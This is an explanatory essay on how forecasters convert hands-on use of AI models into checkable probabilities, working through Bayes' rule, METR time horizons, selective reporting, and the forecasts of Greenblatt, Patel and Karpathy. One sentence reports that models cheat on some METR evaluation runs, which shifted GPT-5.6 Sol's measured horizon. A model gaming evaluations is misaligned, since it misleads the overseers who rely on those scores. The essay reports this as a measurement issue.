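# Turning hands-on experience with AI models into forecasts that others can check

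## From using a model to stating a probability

People who forecast AI progress estimate what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. They draw on trends in test scores, on spending and computing power, and on their own daily use of the models. For example, a programmer might give a job to a coding agent, an AI model that can write files, run programs and correct its mistakes over many steps. She forms an impression of the agent from how far it gets. Such impressions are informal evidence, which means they come from ordinary use of a model, without a fixed set of tasks, a comparison group or a scoring rule.

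Some forecasters convert their impressions into a number, such as a probability, a speed-up factor or a date. A forecast is auditable if its author has written down the observations, this conversion and a resolution rule (what would make the forecast count as right or wrong, stated in advance), so that a stranger can check each of them.

### What one success is worth

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to move an old billing program from one database to another. The job would take her about a day, and she expects the agent to fail. Two hours later, the program runs and its tests pass. That morning, she had put the probability of fast progress at 20%. Fast progress here means that by the end of 2027, coding agents will complete at least half of the software projects that take a skilled engineer a month, and slow progress means that they won't. She now feels that 20% is too low.

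How much too low? Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability theory for revising beliefs, gives the arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its denial. Her 20% is 0.2 / 0.8, or odds of 0.25. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are her odds before the observation, and the posterior odds are her odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose she judges that today's agent had a 60% chance of finishing the job if fast progress is coming, and a 40% chance if it isn't. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and her probability from 20% to about 27% (0.375 / 1.375).

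The size of her update depends on the ratio of the two chances, not on how surprised she is. If she had thought the job far harder and put the chances at 6% and 4%, the success would have astonished her, but the ratio would still be 1.5 and she should still end at 27%. With her original chances, a failure would have lowered her forecast to about 14%, because its ratio is 0.4 / 0.6. A user who raises her forecast after every success but dismisses every failure as something the next model will fix is not following the rule, and nor is a sceptic who counts the failures but calls the successes flukes.

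The 60% and 40% are the weak point. Measured success rates help a little in choosing them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a human four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. The kind of task matters too, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving stacks. But nobody can measure separately how often today's agents would succeed in a world heading for slow progress and in one heading for fast progress, so the engineer has to judge that.

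### What the benchmarks leave out

One afternoon with a billing program is weak evidence. Benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are meant to provide better evidence, but they have gaps, so forecasters still use informal evidence.

Each benchmark covers little ground. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, call even the best ones narrow glimpses, and point out that a test cannot distinguish a bad model from an extremely bad one when both score 0%. It also cannot distinguish between the best models once they all score near the maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate in this way within two years of release. Building harder tests takes time. In 2025, Second Thoughts'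 *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AIs of 2027, because no one had yet built benchmarks difficult enough to challenge them.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, designed a measure to get around this. Its staff introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The procedure is in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task. Then it fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

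P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon: at t = h the probability is exactly one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty and has nothing to do with how long the agent itself runs. Nor does it mean that every task of that length is a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

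A measure like this lets a forecaster say beforehand what each hypothesis predicts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of 8 hours by that August. Instead, he saw somewhat faster progress than before, with a doubling time of around 135 days, compared with about 185 in 2024, and no very large jumps. This result is much less probable if the hypothesis of very fast progress was true than if it was false, so the likelihood ratio is below 1 and the evidence counts against that hypothesis.

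By 2026, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the strongest models well. In January METR (2026) enlarged it to 228 tasks, but only 31 were 8 hours or longer. When a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% lies beyond nearly all the data, and a few results can move it a lot. On 8 May 2026 METR added a notice to its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. It has since tried to extend that range with an update published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. In the six months between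 the notice and the update, anyone who wanted to know how much further the strongest models had come needed other evidence.

Coverage is also incomplete. A horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, while a user has an impression of a model on the day it is released. METR does not promise to test every model, and in early September 2026 its page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a value.

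The kind of work matters too. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. In a January 2026 note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. In terms of Bayes' rule, he is claiming that the likelihood ratio is close to 1. That seems too strong, since mass replacement would surely be less likely if horizons had stalled at ten minutes. But METR largely shares his complaint that the tasks are unrealistic.

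Informal evidence can also support forecasts of slower progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. In ordinary use, people encounter the messiness that benchmarks leave out. METR's November update moves in this direction. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and scored the results themselves, and Newsroom America reports that they found none useful.

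Users tend to express their experience as an uplift and seldom as a time horizon. Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies a worker's output or speed, so 1x means no effect and 2x means the same work takes half the time. The figure is meaningless unless we know which work it covers. If coding takes half of an engineer's week and agents double her speed at coding alone, her whole week's work takes three quarters of the time, which is an uplift of 1.33x. People's sense of how fast they are working is also unreliable, as METR found when it timed software developers in 2025.

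### Five observations or one

Over the following month, the engineer sees the agent succeed at four more tasks: it fixes an old bug, writes a test suite, speeds up a slow query and drafts a migration plan. She gives each success a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the five observations are independent, the ratios multiply, and 1.5^5 is about 7.6. Her odds rise from 0.25 to 1.9, and her probability from 20% to about 66%.

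Are they independent? In this setting the word has a precise meaning. The observations must be independent given each hypothesis: if she already knew which kind of world she was in, the first success would tell her nothing about the second. That is very unlikely here. All five successes came after the same company released the same model. Once she has seen the first, she knows that the new model is good at this sort of work, and the other four are then about as probable under slow progress as under fast. The correct rule for two observations is

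ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

and the later factors are close to 1. Five effects of one model release may be worth little more than 1.5, which leaves her near 27%. So the same five afternoons support either 27% or 66%, depending on an assumption that forecasters rarely state.

Formal evidence has this problem too. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), a single-author preprint, assembled a sample of the public record on AI progress up to August 2026. Of its 71 substantive quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa squares each source's share of the results and adds the squares to get 0.542. The reciprocal is 1.85, which means the results are as concentrated as if fewer than two sources had supplied equal parts of them. He does not criticise METR, whose documentation made the audit possible,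 but argues that measurements from one task collection share their errors, so the 52 results are not 52 replications. Similarly, a forecaster who reads the METR chart, three essays about it and a survey of people who have all seen it does not have five independent pieces of evidence.

### Which attempts the reader hears about

The engineer knows about her own failures, but her readers may not. People tend to report striking successes or failures more often than ordinary results, and this selective reporting can greatly change the likelihood ratio.

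Suppose an attempt at a hard job succeeds with probability 10% under fast progress and 5% under slow progress. If a user makes one attempt and it succeeds, the likelihood ratio of fast to slow progress is 2. If the user instead makes 20 attempts and reports only that at least one succeeded, the probability of that report is 1 − 0.9^20 = 0.878 under fast progress and 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.642 under slow progress. The ratio falls to about 1.37. With 100 attempts it is 1.006, so the report barely helps distinguish fast progress from slow. Readers of a popular feed are in roughly this position. Hundreds of people try a new model on the day of its release and the best result goes to the top, so an impressive result will appear whether progress is fast or slow.

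The full record can even reverse the conclusion. If the user says that exactly one of the 20 attempts succeeded, the ratio is 2 × (0.9 / 0.95)^19, or about 0.72, and the reader should move towards slow progress. With exactly two successes, the ratio is about 1.5. "It worked!" is compatible with all of these results because it leaves out the number of attempts, which the user could add in one line.

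Selective reporting weakens stories of failure at least as much as stories of success. If a sceptic makes the same 20 attempts and reports that at least one failed, that result was practically certain under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is about 1. Screenshots of a model miscounting letters or getting a simple sum wrong can be genuine and still give no reason to change a forecast.

### Three checks

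To decide whether to trust a forecast based on hands-on use, a reader can try to repeat the observation, recompute the probability from it, and score the forecast once its date has passed.

Suppose the engineer publishes her billing program, her instructions and the exact version of the agent. Anyone can then rerun the job, preferably several times because agents can behave differently each time, so her observation passes. But if her post goes on to say only that the experience has "shortened her timelines", it fails the other two checks, because it gives no probabilities to recompute and no event or date to score. Adding the 20%, the 60% and the 40% would make the conversion checkable. To make the forecast checkable, she would have to specify who picks the month-long projects, who decides how long they take a person, and who judges the agents' work.

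A more consequential example is METR's November 2026 report on the 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders can't repeat the observations, which include test scores of three unreleased models. They also can't recompute the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, and METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The speed-up estimate does better on the last check because it has a range and a date, October 2026, so other researchers could show that it was wrong if Anthropic ever releases the scores.

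The estimate could fail every check and still be correct. A reader who trusts METR can treat the report as testimony, and ask how much more likely METR would have been to write "twice" if the pace had doubled than if it had barely changed. But this reasoning doesn't help readers who don't trust METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic who thinks the report leaves out too much, and also Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and wants far more concrete evidence in public.

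Forecasters have had less chance to face the last check than any of the others. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Without resolved forecasts, nobody can assess a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

A forecast can fail a check because of an honest error or because of motivated selection, which is harder to catch. If the engineer multiplies five ratios as though they were independent, she has made an honest error, and anyone who can see the multiplication can correct it. Motivated selection means choosing inputs, knowingly or not, because they support a conclusion she already holds or wants. For example, she might remember the billing program but forget the two jobs that went badly the week before, or settle on 60% and 40% where 55% and 45% would be just as defensible.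 Each choice is reasonable on its own, but it is suspicious if they all favour the same conclusion. If six judgement calls were independent and each was equally likely to lean either way, all six would favour that conclusion by chance one time in 64. But they are seldom independent, because one sincere but mistaken belief about AI can bias all six. A lopsided pattern is therefore a good reason to check the inputs more closely, but a poor reason to accuse anyone.

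Vagueness is a different problem, because a vague forecast makes no definite claim that could be wrong. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as saying there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. The window is clear and the events are fairly clear, but "reasonable chance" could mean 5% or 40%. If six months pass without either event, his statement will look as good as it does now. A prediction that progress will "eventually" hit a wall is just as hard to prove wrong.

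### Judgement inside the models

One alternative to forecasting from impressions is to build an explicit model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, sorted the leading forecasts of 2022 into model-based and judgement-based ones. A model-based forecast is the output of explicit assumptions and parameters. A judgement-based forecast is what a person or group believes, all things considered, perhaps after looking at several models. In Epoch's weighted averages, the median date for transformative or general AI was 2089 for the model-based forecasts and 2045 for the judgement-based ones. Epoch took the gap to mean that people were relying on information or reasoning that none of the models contained, which is still useful to know even though the dates are now only of historical interest.

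A model has an advantage under the second check because its assumptions are written down, so a stranger can change one and see how far the date moves. But someone still has to choose those assumptions. The model that Epoch's staff rated highest, Cotra's "biological anchors", estimates the computation needed to train a transformative AI from analogies with brains and evolution. The estimate ranges from about 10^24 to 10^52 operations depending on the analogy, and Cotra had to use judgment to decide how much weight each analogy should get, because no measurement settles it.

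Even the measured inputs depend on judgement. METR has to decide how to treat runs in which a model cheats, and when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it found that the model's horizon depended heavily on that decision. METR also has to estimate how long its tasks take people. In March 2026, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in those times might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

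If horizons double every four months, a 30% cut in the horizon is about half a doubling and delays reaching any given threshold by about two months. A 60% cut delays it by a little over five. The choice of what to forecast matters far more. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of five to seven doublings. If both kinds of work improve at the same pace, a forecaster who means "software tasks" and a reader who takes that to mean "computer work" will have dates about two years apart because of the difference in definition alone.

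## Ryan Greenblatt's shortened forecast of early 2026

Between January 2025 and March 2026, Ryan Greenblatt twice revised his probability that AI research and development (AI R&D) would be fully automated by the end of 2028. He put it at about 25% at the start of 2025, cut it to about 15% in August after GPT-5 came out, and raised it to 26% in early 2026. He explained the increase in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. SWE stands for software engineering.

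He had reached the 15% by a chain of steps. He saw only about a 25% chance that models would succeed on month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, because time horizons would have to double every 96 days and he expected them to double about every 170. After that, he thought automating research engineering would probably take well over a year, and automating the rest of AI R&D roughly another three months to a year and a half. His 2026 post starts from what he had seen models do and doesn't use a similar chain of steps.

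### Months of software work

Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 beat Greenblatt's expectations, both on benchmarks and in other evidence. He gave this little weight, since some releases will always be better than expected. But then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, and the next versions of Codex probably did too. He estimates that METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every 3.5 months in 2025 and then jumped at the start of 2026, although he calls the measurement of that jump unreliable.

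He was more surprised by a narrower class of work: software tasks that an AI can check easily and cheaply, and that need no ideas beyond those already on the internet. Writing a faster replacement for an existing program is typical. The AI writes tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats the process. It can still make progress after bad mistakes because the next round of tests exposes many of them.

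Greenblatt had seen AIs complete tasks of this kind that would take people months or years. The demonstrations by other people included a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions) that Claude wrote almost entirely on its own, some cybersecurity results, and work that METR and Epoch AI had yet to release.

He also ran trials with software he had written to coordinate AI agents on a long job. He gave it two projects that would take people 3 to 30 years of work, and guidance that took him an hour or two to write. He thought the AIs did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their program matched or nearly matched a large closed-source product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked features. In the other, he expected the result to be impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source alternative. The code quality was low, and he had to nudge the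 AIs to keep going and to tidy up after themselves.

The AIs made impressive progress but didn't finish the projects. Three months of work is less than 1% of a 30-year project, and twelve months is a third of a 3-year project. METR's horizon is based on completed tasks, so months of progress on an unfinished project do not amount to a horizon of months. Greenblatt tentatively estimated that the 50% horizon for such tasks on 1 March 2026 was between a month and several years. A range from one month to three years spans a factor of 36, or about five doublings.

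The phrase "months of work" is also somewhat ambiguous here. A large team whose members each spent only a few days on a project could often make steady progress by fixing one failing test at a time. If the AIs succeed in the same way, the demonstrations may show a horizon of a few days, applied many times.

Greenblatt's forecast for the end of 2026 suggests that length is a poor guide to difficulty on these tasks. He expected a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If the two are 4,000 and 16 working hours, b is about 0.4 in the logistic curve from the previous section. That curve is so flat that a model would still succeed on 28% of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon. He says in a footnote that most of the variation is between tasks, because some contain a part that the AI can't do and others don't. Completing one year-long project is therefore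 weak evidence that the AI will complete the next one.

### Poor judgement

The AIs did much worse on the AI research task. Greenblatt asked them to improve something that people had already optimised heavily, and they made progress that would take a strong professional between a few days and a little over a week. They had few good ideas, spent most of their time on small adjustments and wasted more time waiting for runs to finish. This trial is closer to the forecast's subject, AI R&D, than the software projects are, and the AIs achieved at most a tenth as much in it.

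He thinks the main obstacle is that AIs have poor "taste" and judgement, by which he means the ability to make sensible choices when the right answer isn't obvious. In his attempts to automate safety research, the AIs could do a day to a few weeks of fairly straightforward work, and he often made up for their poor taste by having them do far more low-value work. He believes taste improves much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks. One explanation he offers is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, the initial phase when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and that pretraining progress is perhaps two to three times slower than AI progress overall.

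Greenblatt concluded that METR's scores were low mostly because of real limits on what the models can do, rather than because its agents lacked a good set-up like his. The set-up explanation would have supported a forecast of fast progress.

Most AI R&D doesn't resemble the tasks the AIs did best. Writing an optimised version of a precisely specified experiment is an exception, but much research requires expensive experiments, or taste in choosing and interpreting them. Greenblatt therefore expected that excellent performance on easily checked software would by default speed up an AI company moderately, until another bottleneck limited it. To use expensive experiments more efficiently than top human experts, AIs would need taste as good as theirs, which he thought was at least several years away at the current rate.

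So a sceptic could accept all of Greenblatt's observations and still barely change their forecast. If a lack of taste is what holds back automation, AIs that excel at easily checked software are almost as likely to appear when progress is slow as when it is fast.

Greenblatt gives four reasons for a larger update. He hadn't thought AIs would be able to do these tasks by now, so he raised his estimate of their general ability. Each doubling of their horizon on such tasks also seems to come faster than the last, and this began earlier than he expected. Strong performance on these tasks may accelerate AI R&D more than the default suggests, because much current progress comes from unglamorous research that a very fast engineer with mediocre taste could speed up. Finally, fairly simple improvements in how people set up their agents seem to help more than he had assumed.

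The point about general ability seems strongest because it rests on a prediction that turned out wrong. The claim about faster-than-exponential growth is plausible but hard to verify without a fixed set of such tasks.

### From 15% to 26%, or to 30%

Greenblatt puts the probability at "a bit below 30%", up from around 15%. A footnote gives separate figures for two milestones. He gives 26% to full automation, which means that firing all the humans would slow AI R&D by only about 5%. He gives 30% to a weaker milestone he calls AI R&D parity, at which a company would be better off firing everyone who works on AI R&D than going back to the AI of 2020, though people might still contribute a good deal.

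He states no likelihood ratios, but Bayes' rule gives the ones that his figures imply:

15% to 26%: (0.26 / 0.74) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 2.0

15% to 30%: (0.30 / 0.70) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 2.4

Only the factor of 2.0 compares forecasts for the same milestone, because his earlier 15% was for full automation and the 30% is for parity. A reader who remembers the update as "from 15% to 30%" will overestimate the strength of the evidence, because the extra factor of 1.2 comes entirely from the change of milestone. If the evidence bore equally on both milestones, his earlier probability for parity would have been about 18%.

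Rounding matters at least as much, because "around 15%" might mean 13% or 17%, which would make the ratio for full automation about 2.4 or 1.7.

Whichever figure one uses, a ratio of around 2 is modest, less than the engineer with the billing program would get from two independent successes at 1.5 each. That seems about right, because the evidence is striking but comes mostly from a kind of work that makes up a small part of AI R&D.

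Greenblatt's early 2026 update almost exactly reversed the one he made in 2025. When he went from 25% to 15% in 2025, the implied ratio was 0.53, and multiplying this by the 2026 ratio of 2.0 gives 1.05. His new timelines were therefore shorter than in August 2025 but about the same as in January 2025.

### Applying the three checks

Outsiders can repeat few of Greenblatt's observations. He doesn't identify the two software projects or the AI research task, saying only that he has "a few reasons", and he withholds his exact cybersecurity results. He also used his own set-up. He reports that runs with different prompts and settings gave surprisingly similar results, which is reassuring, but readers can't check this. His figures for how many months of work the AIs had done are his own estimates, whereas METR times professionals on most of its tasks.

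Greenblatt does better at avoiding selective reporting. He says what kinds of task he tried and describes the disappointing research task alongside the software projects. But the record is incomplete, because for some optimisation problems and some of METR's harder tasks he says only that the AIs made quite a bit of progress.

Readers can see the 15%, the 26% and the four reasons, but not how much each reason contributed. If all four contributed equally to the doubling of the odds, each would multiply the odds by about 1.19, and a reader who rejected one of them would end at about 23%. If the surprise about general ability accounted for the whole increase, rejecting it would take the reader back to 15%, and rejecting any other reason would change nothing. The reasons also overlap, since all of them draw on the same few models. Greenblatt does warn against double-counting one effect, the speed-up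 in AI progress as automation approaches, which his earlier forecast already assumed.

His 2025 post is easier to check. He gave a 25% chance that AI would reliably complete month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and thought it unlikely that full automation would follow by the end of that year. If "unlikely" means less than 50%, this route contributes less than 12.5 of his 15 percentage points. The rest must come from cases in which AI reaches month-long tasks later but full automation still arrives by the end of 2028. Readers can judge whether that is plausible, but the 2026 post doesn't allow a similar check.

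The 2026 forecast's greatest strength is that it can be scored, because it has defined milestones and a date. But both milestones depend on what would happen if a company fired all its researchers. No company is likely to try this, so somebody will have to judge whether the milestones have been met. The forecast also mostly leaves out aggressive government action to slow AI, an omission Greenblatt says may be a mistake. If governments did take such action, people could disagree about whether a missed date counted against him.

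The result alone may be weak evidence about which of his forecasts was better. Greenblatt lowered his probability that AI R&D will not be fully automated by the end of 2028 from 85% to 74%. If it is not automated by then, the result will favour his old forecast by a ratio of only 1.15. If it is, the result will favour the new one by a ratio of about 1.7. His prediction that AI will reach horizons of years to decades on easily checked tasks by the end of 2026 comes due much sooner, but he names no set of tasks on which to measure it.

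Greenblatt gives a median date for parity and another, about 3.5 years later, for AI that beats top human experts at essentially any work they can do remotely. The gap between these dates is longer than the wait he expects between the two milestones, which has a median of only about 1.75 years, provided that parity arrives before 2035. Each milestone has some chance of taking a very long time, and these long delays push the later median out by more than the typical wait. He also expects the wait to be shorter if parity comes early.

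### A fivefold error

Greenblatt volunteers that he was wrong to predict that horizons on easily checked tasks would be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite. He now puts the factor at around 20 for such tasks that need no new ideas, and thinks well over 100 is plausible. Going from 4 to 20 is 2.3 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the 2025 pace. He points out that the error is clear from his earlier predictions, which readers can check because he wrote the number down.

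Greenblatt thinks horizons are two to three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies than on METR's suite. Together, his figures imply that the same model has a horizon 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software than on ordinary company work. This could explain a lot of disagreement about informal evidence. Someone who tries a model on a tidy, self-contained project and someone who uses it on an old company codebase will get very different impressions, and both may be accurate.

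He also admits that his probabilities are unstable. In the last week before publishing, he moved moderately towards longer timelines just by thinking about the question a little more. If he had thought for another week and settled on 22% instead of 26%, the implied likelihood ratio would have been 1.6 instead of 2.0, even with no new evidence.

Greenblatt defends publishing numbers like these by saying that his unrounded guesses are probably very slightly better than rounded ones, even though he is likely to revise them. A better reason is that "substantially shorter timelines" would be too vague on its own, whereas readers can see from the 26% that he still thinks full automation by the end of 2028 is unlikely. He can also use numbers to show where he disagrees with others. His median for parity is early 2031, about a year later than Ajeya Cotra's for a comparable milestone. For parity across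 the wider industrial base that AI depends on, his median is late 2034 and hers is mid-2032, although his milestone also includes winning wars.

Readers may mistake the 26% for a measurement. Greenblatt tries to prevent this by saying how easily the number changes.

### Estimating the present

Forecasting when AI will automate AI R&D also requires estimating how much it helps now. Greenblatt gave his estimate in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which describes the start of April 2026. He estimated that AI tools at OpenAI and Anthropic were as useful as making people 1.6 times faster at engineering, up from about 1.4 times at the start of the year. Engineering here includes design decisions and meetings as well as writing code. He estimated that the tools sped up overall AI progress much less, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.2.

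Greenblatt's 1.6x is his estimate of how much faster an engineer would have to work, without AI tools, to be as well off as she is with them. He thinks her current work might take 3 to 20 times as long without AI, but that ratio overstates the benefit because people have changed what they work on. Suppose she used to spend her week on one important feature, and now spends a day of it producing ten minor charts that would have taken her two weeks by hand. AI made her ten times faster on that day's work, but she would never have spent two weeks on the charts.

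He also explains why 1.6x shrinks to 1.2x or less. Engineering is only part of the labour that goes into better algorithms, and researchers also need computing power for experiments. Better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more data. If these parts add up, his overall figures imply that AI was making algorithmic progress about 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. Readers can recompute this range, but he doesn't show how he got to it from 1.6x.

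Greenblatt also doesn't show where the 1.6x comes from. He says at the start that he will generally state his best guesses without arguing for them or explaining how confident he is. This is reasonable for a quick overview, but it means the estimates fail the first two checks almost completely. That matters more because other forecasters have since drawn on them.

They can still be compared with later evidence. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt suggested that AI might speed up research engineering by around 2x by early 2027. The 1.6x seems roughly on course for that, but it is his own guess, so it isn't an independent check on his forecast. In Redwood Research's later post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he raised the engineering figure to about 1.75x while disputing a much higher one from Anthropic,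 and still placed his median for parity about five years away.

In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that improves AI).

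METR's estimate isn't directly comparable with Greenblatt's April estimates, because it describes one company six months later and covers only its models' progress on well-specified tasks. Some of the acceleration also had causes other than AI, and METR's plausible range starts at 1.3x, where his ends. Still, METR's central estimate suggests that his were too low, and he had already underestimated AIs' performance on easily checked software. In August 2025, he had reported the opposite error, that he had expected more progress on software tasks that year than he saw.

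## Hands-on use as a reason to expect slower progress

Greenblatt's trials led him to expect AI R&D automation sooner, but others have cited their own use of models as a reason to expect slower progress. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, did so in his 2 June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.

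### Patel's podcast tools

Patel (2025) estimates that he spent over a hundred hours building small tools to help produce his show. He had language models tidy up automatic transcripts, pick clips to post on social media and write essays with him passage by passage. He thought these jobs should suit the models perfectly because they are short and involve only text, but he rated the results 5 out of 10.

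He blames the models' lack of continual learning, which means getting better at a job by doing it. When he rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Longer instructions didn't make up for this. He compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. He therefore still hires people, who learn over months what he and his audience like.

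Nobody can reproduce Patel's score of 5 out of 10, because he gives no transcripts, prompts or scoring rule. Anyone can confirm that models forget between sessions by opening a new one, but forecasters on all sides already knew this, so it gave them little reason to change their minds. His hundred hours of use added evidence that forgetting matters, at least in jobs where quality depends on one person's preferences.

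Patel would take an even bet on two forecasts. The first is that by 2028, AI will be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices, and do them as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The second is that by 2032, AI will be able to learn on the job as easily and quickly as a person, for any white-collar work.

He bases the tax date partly on an analogy between AI's use of computers today, which he thinks is about where language was with GPT-2, and OpenAI's four-year path from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Four years from June 2025 is mid-2029, so he must have taken off between five and seventeen months without showing how. For 2032, he says that seven years is a long time, because seven years earlier GPT-1 had only just come out. Neither date comes from the hundred hours, in which he learned what was missing but not how long it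 would take to arrive. In October 2025, he said he had no prior about whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, replied that he agreed with most of the essay but gave an even chance of human-like learning by the end of 2028. He expected AI to be speeding up AI research so much by then that ideas that feel like 2032 would arrive in 2028. The two men accept the same observation, but their dates differ by about four years because of this separate assumption about the speed of research.

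The tax bet is fairly easy to score because it specifies a business, a job and a standard. The learning bet is harder to score because people could argue for years about what counts as "any white collar work". Even a clear result would be weak evidence for either forecast. If the yearly chance is constant and reaches 50% after seven years, Patel's forecast implies about 29% by the end of 2028, compared with Kokotajlo's 50%. Success by then would favour Kokotajlo by a ratio of only 0.50 / 0.29, or about 1.7, and failure would favour Patel by 0.71 / 0.50, or about 1.4. Patel thinks the yearly chance is higher this decade than next, which would bring both ratios closer to 1.

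Six months later, his forecast had barely changed. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, although he expected AI companies to release partial versions in 2026. The 5-to-10-year range runs from late 2030 to late 2035 and includes his earlier date.

### Karpathy's chatbot

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, explained his own longer timelines to Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview published on 17 October 2025. He had just released nanochat, which took him a little over a month to write. Its code, about 8,000 lines, covers every step of building a simple version of ChatGPT. He wrote much of it himself, with a model completing lines as he typed, because coding agents had been little help.

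Karpathy's main complaint was that the agents kept mistaking his code for ordinary code. For example, he had written his own routine to combine results from the eight processors nanochat trains on, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard one. They also added safeguards he didn't need and used outdated functions. He called the agents "not net useful" for this work.

The agents did help with a report made of routine code, and with rewriting one component in Rust, a programming language he didn't know well. For the rewrite, he had a working version to compare against and tests to run. This fits Greenblatt's finding a few months later that AIs are strongest when they can check their work.

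Patel pointed out that forecasts of an AI explosion depend on AIs finding improvements to AI code, which they seemed to be worst at. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were a bit longer. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how much longer the timelines should be.

When Patel asked why a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy said he was relying on intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. The problems seemed solvable but difficult to him, and he said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." He recalled that researchers had tried to build full agents too early more than once, including in his own project at OpenAI, where agents tried to learn to use web pages by trial and error. That history is a good reason to distrust enthusiasts. But he doesn't say which problems he averaged or how long he gave each, so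 nobody can recompute the ten years. Fortune (2025) reports that he called his timeline "five to ten times pessimistic" compared with many public predictions. Taken literally, this puts those predictions at one to two years.

Karpathy's forecast would also be hard to score. He was describing agents that a company could use like an employee or an intern, although the title mentions AGI. Willison (2025) noted that not everyone uses the word "agent" this way. Someone could reasonably say in 2030 that such agents had arrived, and someone else could still deny it in 2035.

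### Karpathy's notes of January 2026

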